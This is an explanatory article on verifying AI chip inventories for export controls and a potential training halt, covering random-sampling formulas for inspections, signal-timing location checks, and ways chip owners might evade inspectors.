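If an officer checks a license for 8,000 H100s by visiting Example Cloud's two sites and counts 8,000, the officer can reasonably rate the check favorable. The count shows that the company had about the right number of chips on the days of the visits, provided the chips were real.

If Example Cloud has a license for 8,000 H100s and an officer counts 8,000 on site, the count doesn't show that they are the licensed chips. The company may also have bought 2,000 H100s from a reseller in a deal that needed no license, in which case it should have 10,000. If it then sold 2,000 of the licensed chips to a smuggler, the officer would still count 8,000, which matches the license.

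A low count is also hard to interpret, because the license doesn't show whether the exporter shipped all 8,000 chips or where else the company might keep them.

#### Moving chips between visits

Trucking racks from North to South hid 480 missing chips in the earlier example, but the same trick can hide many more. Suppose a company has a license for 8,000 chips and claims to keep 2,000 at each of four sites. If the officer visits one site a week, the company can sell 6,000 chips and move the remaining 2,000 to each site before the officer arrives.

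An officer who recorded identifiers would see the same 2,000 identifiers at every site. Even with a partial record, the officer would probably detect the smaller fraud at Example Cloud. If the officer read the identifiers of 300 randomly chosen chips at North and another 300 at South a week later, the officer would have about a 94% chance of reading at least one of the 480 moved chips at both sites.

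A list from an earlier visit makes the check easier still. Example Cloud's South site held 3,200 chips in January, and 480 of them were gone by May. An inspector with the January list could pick 20 numbers at random and ask to see those chips. There is about a 95% chance that at least one would be missing.

### How many chips does an inspector have to read?

The number depends mostly on how many chips are missing. Suppose a list has N chips, of which d are missing, and the inspector chooses n at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it stays out with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d missing chips stay out is approximately:

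(1 − n/N)^d

For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to equal 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on the list are missing, the inspector has to read about 300. If only 80 are missing, the inspector has to read about 3,675. An inspector who read 300 would detect the smaller loss only 21% of the time.

The next table applies the formula to other cases, including the world's stock of about 20 million AI chips. The last three rows use the numbers of hidden H100s that could reach the proposed caps of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP in a year.

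| Chips on the list | Missing | Chips to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 480 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 3,675 |
| 20 million | 80 | 735,000 |
| 20 million | 800 | 75,000 |
| 20 million | 80,000 | 750 |

When 80 chips are missing, the inspector has to read about 3.7% of the list, whether the list covers one site or the whole world. But under a cap of 10^27, 750 readings worldwide would be enough. The worldwide figures are rough because the stock includes chips slower and faster than the H100, and because sending inspectors to randomly chosen chips in dozens of countries would be slow.

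A random sample of 3,675 chips is less than 4% of the 100,000 at a site with eight-chip servers, but it would be spread over about 3,200 of the 12,500 servers, or roughly a quarter. At five minutes per server, a team of ten would need between three and four working days. If the inspector can query the chips electronically, they can check all 100,000 instead of a sample. Sampling is most useful when someone has to plug in a machine, open it or compare it with a label.

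An authority could spread the checks over four quarterly visits of about 930 chips each. If 80 chips stayed missing all year, it would again have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was gone. But by the last visit, those 80 H100s could have finished a run of 10^24 FLOP.

A sample of 3,675 would contain about three of the 80 missing chips on average, so an inspector who got a positive result would know that chips are missing but not how many. The obvious next step is to read every chip at the site.

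### What the formula assumes

The 95% figure holds only if the list is complete, the choice is random, the owner has no warning and the identifiers are reliable, and each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

The list an inspector samples from has to include any missing chips. If Sample Compute sold 240 chips and removed them from its own asset list, an inspector could check every remaining entry and find nothing wrong. The sample should therefore come from the manufacturers' sales records or from an earlier inspection.

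The list also has to be current. If chips failed at the daily rate assumed earlier and owners replaced each one, a sample of 3,675 chips from a 90-day-old list would include about 33 that had been replaced, in addition to about three diverted chips.

BIS picks suspicious shipments to check rather than drawing them at random. The inspector general's May audit found that one specialist searched transactions from the last 12 months while another went back five years, and that most showed no sign of using the bureau's targeting guide. Specialists also relied on manual searches and spreadsheets to screen millions of shipping records. Targeting suspicious shipments probably catches more smugglers per visit than a random draw would, but the results can't support a statement such as "there is a 95% chance that fewer than 80 chips are missing". For that, an authority also needs some random checks,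 and inspectors should make the random draw themselves when they arrive.

Warning the owner weakens the check, by an amount that depends on how far away the missing chips are and how much notice the owner gets. If Example Cloud learns two weeks ahead that inspectors are coming, it can bring back chips from another country. If inspectors announce the visit but not which chips they will check, the company has to bring back every missing chip to be sure of passing, which it could still do if it had sold none of them. Naming the chips on arrival and asking to see them within an hour gives the company no time to fetch any, but this helps only if the chips were already away when the visit began.

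A forged label or copied key can let a substitute chip pass inspection. If the inspector's test catches only half of the substitutes, the sample has to double, to about 7,350 chips in the case with 80 missing. If the test never catches them, no sample is large enough. The inspector would do better to use attestation on fewer chips than to read labels on thousands.

### The same calculation for plutonium

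The International Atomic Energy Agency uses this kind of formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material its inspectors should measure. The agency starts from the amount that could be enough for a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If each container in a store holds 100 grams, a thief would have to empty 80 of them, so d is 80. If the store has 1,000 containers, inspectors would need to measure about 37 for a 95% chance of detecting the theft.

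An authority enforcing a halt could plan its samples the same way, with d as the number of chips needed for a banned run. Choosing d would be more political than it is for plutonium, because d depends on the training cap and on how long the authority is willing to let a hidden cluster run.

The comparison with plutonium is less helpful once all the chips are present, because an H100 can be used for a banned training run without leaving its rack, while plutonium has to leave its container to be used in a bomb.

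A thief could also steal plutonium by taking a little from each container, so inspectors have to measure the contents of some containers carefully instead of only counting them. The nearest equivalent for AI chips is removing some of the eight chips from a server. An inspector who reads only the server's label would miss the loss, which is another reason to sample individual chips rather than whole servers.

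### Which methods can establish a chip's location?

Inspectors can't be at every site, so researchers have looked for ways to check chips remotely. The most detailed comparison is an October 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation using GPS, estimates from nearby networks, or signal timing.

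Feldgoise and his colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. He told Tavenner that only physical inspection and signal timing met all four criteria. All the other methods were too insecure, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. He and his colleagues recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

Security is hard to achieve because the owner of a diverted chip has a strong reason to cheat. An owner can edit an inventory before submitting it and choose what a camera records. Avellar adds that someone could use AI to fake a video feed. GPS is usually accurate to within 3 to 100 meters, but it depends on the chip reporting its own position and works poorly indoors, where data centers keep their chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts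 the cost of faking a GPS signal at as little as $200.

### How signal timing works

Signal timing, also called delay-based or ping-based location verification, uses the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and sends it back. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

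Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of total delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an article in AI Frontiers, cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If the company had claimed that the chips were in Mumbai, timing their replies to a server there could have tested the claim. A chip that replied within 3 milliseconds over fiber would be at most 300 kilometers away. Moscow is about 5,000 kilometers from Mumbai, so a reply from there would take at least 50 milliseconds. The owner could delay a reply but couldn't make it arrive sooner, because the signal can't travel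 faster than light does in fiber.

Part of the delay comes from traffic, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its reply. A chip in Mumbai might therefore take 60 milliseconds to answer when these delays are long. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is only a reason to try again, use another landmark or send someone.

Some location methods estimate distance from typical internet delays, and an evader could distort the estimate by using a fast private line. IAPS gives the example of dark fiber, which is cable not shared with ordinary internet traffic. The speed of light still limits how far away a chip can be, but a radio link can carry signals about 50% faster than fiber, so a strict inspector should allow 150 kilometers per millisecond instead of 100.

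#### What the timing can and can't distinguish

IAPS says chips can be located to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method and the landmarks. Showing that a chip isn't in a particular country is easier than finding it anywhere in the world with no prior idea of its location, which still has unsolved problems. IAPS thinks the ability to rule out a country is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

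Export controls often require only a chip's approximate location, which is easier to establish, but inspectors checking a halt need an address. If Example Cloud's North and South sites are 30 kilometers apart, the difference in round-trip time could be as little as 0.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily hide it. Signal timing might therefore not reveal that racks had moved from one site to the other.

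The landmarks can query both sites at the same time, which an officer can't do alone. Example Cloud would then gain nothing by trucking racks between the sites, and the inspector could compare the replies with the list to identify the 480 chips that hadn't responded.

With only a license record, the inspector would learn much less from the same replies. The inspector would have 7,520 keys and a licensed total of 8,000, but couldn't tell whether the keys belonged to the licensed chips. IAPS recommends combining signal timing with a central registry of chips, and thinks this would prevent most groups other than states from carrying out large-scale deception.

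#### Keys, software and landmarks

The key extraction that Tee and Happel warn about also threatens signal timing. A small device near the landmark could use a copied key to respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometers away.

According to TRT World, Nvidia's software measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. A halt would need landmark servers that other governments trust. Every region with many AI chips would also need landmarks nearby, because a landmark 3,000 kilometers away can't show which side of a border a chip is on.

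### Ten million simulated cases

Feldgoise and his colleagues compared the cost-effectiveness of physical inspection and signal timing, the two methods that met their criteria. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection in every scenario.

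IAPS estimates that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. By Kessler's figures, BIS spends $122 million a year on an enforcement unit with 299 positions, or about $408,000 per position. At that rate, $1 million would pay for roughly two and a half officers for a year, who would make some 330 checks at the 2025 pace. A timing system could query every chip in a large fleet daily. A system meant to withstand governments would probably cost more than IAPS estimates, but it would still have a large advantage over officers in checking chips that are running.

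The result is useful for BIS, which wants to catch as many smuggled chips as it can with a small budget, but less useful for choosing how to enforce a halt, because the cheapest detections are not necessarily the ones that prevent a banned run. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 H100s and signal timing exposes 900 at very low cost. The other 100 may be in crates, where signal timing can't find them at any price, and 100 H100s are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days.

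Feldgoise acknowledges that signal timing has serious limitations and sees physical inspection as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably combine signal timing with a small number of physical inspections. The number needed depends on what the owners do with their chips.

### What happens when the chips are switched off?

A chip without power can't respond to a landmark server. This is a limited problem in ordinary business, because a company that has paid about $272,000 for the chips in one server normally wants to use them. IAPS therefore treats a chip that stops reporting as suspicious and worth investigating.

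During a halt, it would be normal for many chips not to respond to challenges. Suppose Example Cloud has to switch off 6,000 of its 8,000 H100s and may run finished models on the other 2,000. The landmarks would receive responses from only those 2,000. If the company then sold some of the 6,000, the landmarks would detect no change, and the buyer could run the chips without answering any challenges.

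Avellar notes that signal timing also gives little information about new chips during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has installed them. It could not detect the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong while they stayed in their boxes.

An inspector could deal with this by asking the owner to switch on a random sample. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 80 of the 6,000 were missing, the inspector would need to sample about 220 chips. Each reply would have to come soon after the request, and from close by, so that the owner couldn't retrieve a chip from elsewhere. The owner would have to keep the racks connected to power and a network, which some governments might dislike because it would make the chips easier to restart.

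The alternative is to disconnect the chips and guard them. Inspectors could put numbered seals on the racks, install cameras at the doors and return now and then to check both. This needs more people than signal timing but doesn't depend on software or secret keys. It is easier for an owner with one large hall than for one with dozens of small server rooms. If the chips are in boxes, inspectors could test a sample of the contents and then seal the boxes.

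Leaving all the chips running would keep them visible, but it would use a lot of electricity and leave them ready for training. An authority that chose this option would have to check closely what the chips were running.

### Combining visits and remote checks

Avellar recommends methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. The methods use signal timing to look for problems, then a video inspection or a visit when something looks wrong. On-site inspections are effective but expensive, so Avellar would reserve them for risky exports. In a video inspection, an auditor can direct the walkthrough, which at least prevents the company from choosing the whole route in advance.

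This order works well when most chips are running and most owners are honest. In a halt, visits would have to come first at sites with many idle chips. Signal timing could then cover the chips still permitted to run, which would free inspectors for the others.

Avellar suggests that exporters could carry out some checks instead of BIS, or that BIS could accredit independent auditors, although no such accreditation system exists yet. Auditors could make many more visits than 65 officers. They would need protection from commercial pressure, because an auditor paid by the data center has a reason to overlook a few missing chips. This risk would be lower if the authority chose the auditor and the sample.

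Foreign governments might not accept findings from auditors accredited by BIS. Inspectors who answer to an international body, as under the treaty draft, could carry out the same checks instead.
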